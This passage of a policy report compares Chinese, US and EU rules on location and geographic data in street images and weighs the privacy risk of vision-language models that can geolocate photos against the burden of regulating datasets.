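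European data protection law protects places only through the people connected with them, whereas China also treats some images of places as sensitive for national security reasons. Under its vehicle data rules, in force since October 2021, "important data" includes geographic information and traffic flows around military zones and government offices at county level or above, as well as images from outside the car that contain faces or number plates. Companies must store important data in China and pass a security assessment before sending it abroad.

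A street image with blurred faces and plates would no longer meet one part of this definition, but an image of the road beside a military base could still meet another. In 2022 China's Ministry of Natural Resources also declared that a car collecting coordinates, images or laser scans of its surroundings is carrying out a survey. Surveying requires a licence, so a foreign carmaker has to work with a licensed Chinese company.

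The US Commerce Department's January 2025 rule on connected vehicles regulates equipment, not images. It bans certain Chinese and Russian software for vehicle communications and automated driving from model year 2027, and certain communications hardware from model year 2030. The department was partly concerned that a foreign government could use cars' cameras and other sensors to gather data on drivers and American infrastructure. The rule does not stop an American company from publishing street images from car cameras for anyone to download.

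A separate Justice Department rule, in effect since April 2025, restricts transfers of precise location data to China, Russia and four other countries. Data counts as precise if it locates a person or device to within 1,000 metres, which the best models can sometimes do from a photograph alone. The restrictions apply to any amount of such data from around listed government sites.

These laws show why a list of personal attributes is not enough. A dataset owner whose images cross borders should add military sites, power stations and similar places to the list, even if nobody appears in the pictures.

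### How much caution is reasonable?

The campaign group Privacy International argues in a February 2026 report that vision-language models "can transform an ordinary photograph into sensitive personal information", even after someone has removed the GPS data. It wrote the report with researchers at three universities and with funding from the UK AI Security Institute. The immediate risks it lists include covert surveillance, discriminatory policing and doxxing (publishing someone's private details to expose them). It adds that people may become less willing to protest or speak freely if any photograph can show where they were. It calls for consistent rules on assessing and reducing these risks.

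The geolocation tests strongly support the claim about what the models can do. The list of harms mostly describes what could happen, so the owner of a particular dataset cannot use it to judge how likely each harm is. The likelihood would differ between motorway frames and clips that start at volunteers' homes.

Critics of European data protection worry that it covers too much. Truth on the Market, a law and economics blog, argues that regulators have stretched the GDPR into a "law of everything" and would read any new exemptions narrowly. If every street picture that a model can locate became personal data, a team mapping potholes might owe legal duties to thousands of people it has no wish to identify. Geolocation also has benefits. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (2025) mentions disaster response, navigation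 and geography teaching, and Privacy International itself mentions robotics and investigative journalism.

The law already eases some of this burden. Under Article 14 of the GDPR, someone who obtains personal data from another organisation does not have to notify each person if that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. Campaigners fear that lawmakers will now loosen the rules too much. In *AI* (2026), the campaign group noyb objects that the member states' position would create "massive loopholes for AI".

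Testing would help separate the cases. If the best attacks on the pothole pictures do no better than guessing, there is little reason to impose heavy duties on the team. In the ten-city example, the model predicted the city correctly for three quarters of the drives, although the volunteers had been promised that their city would stay private.
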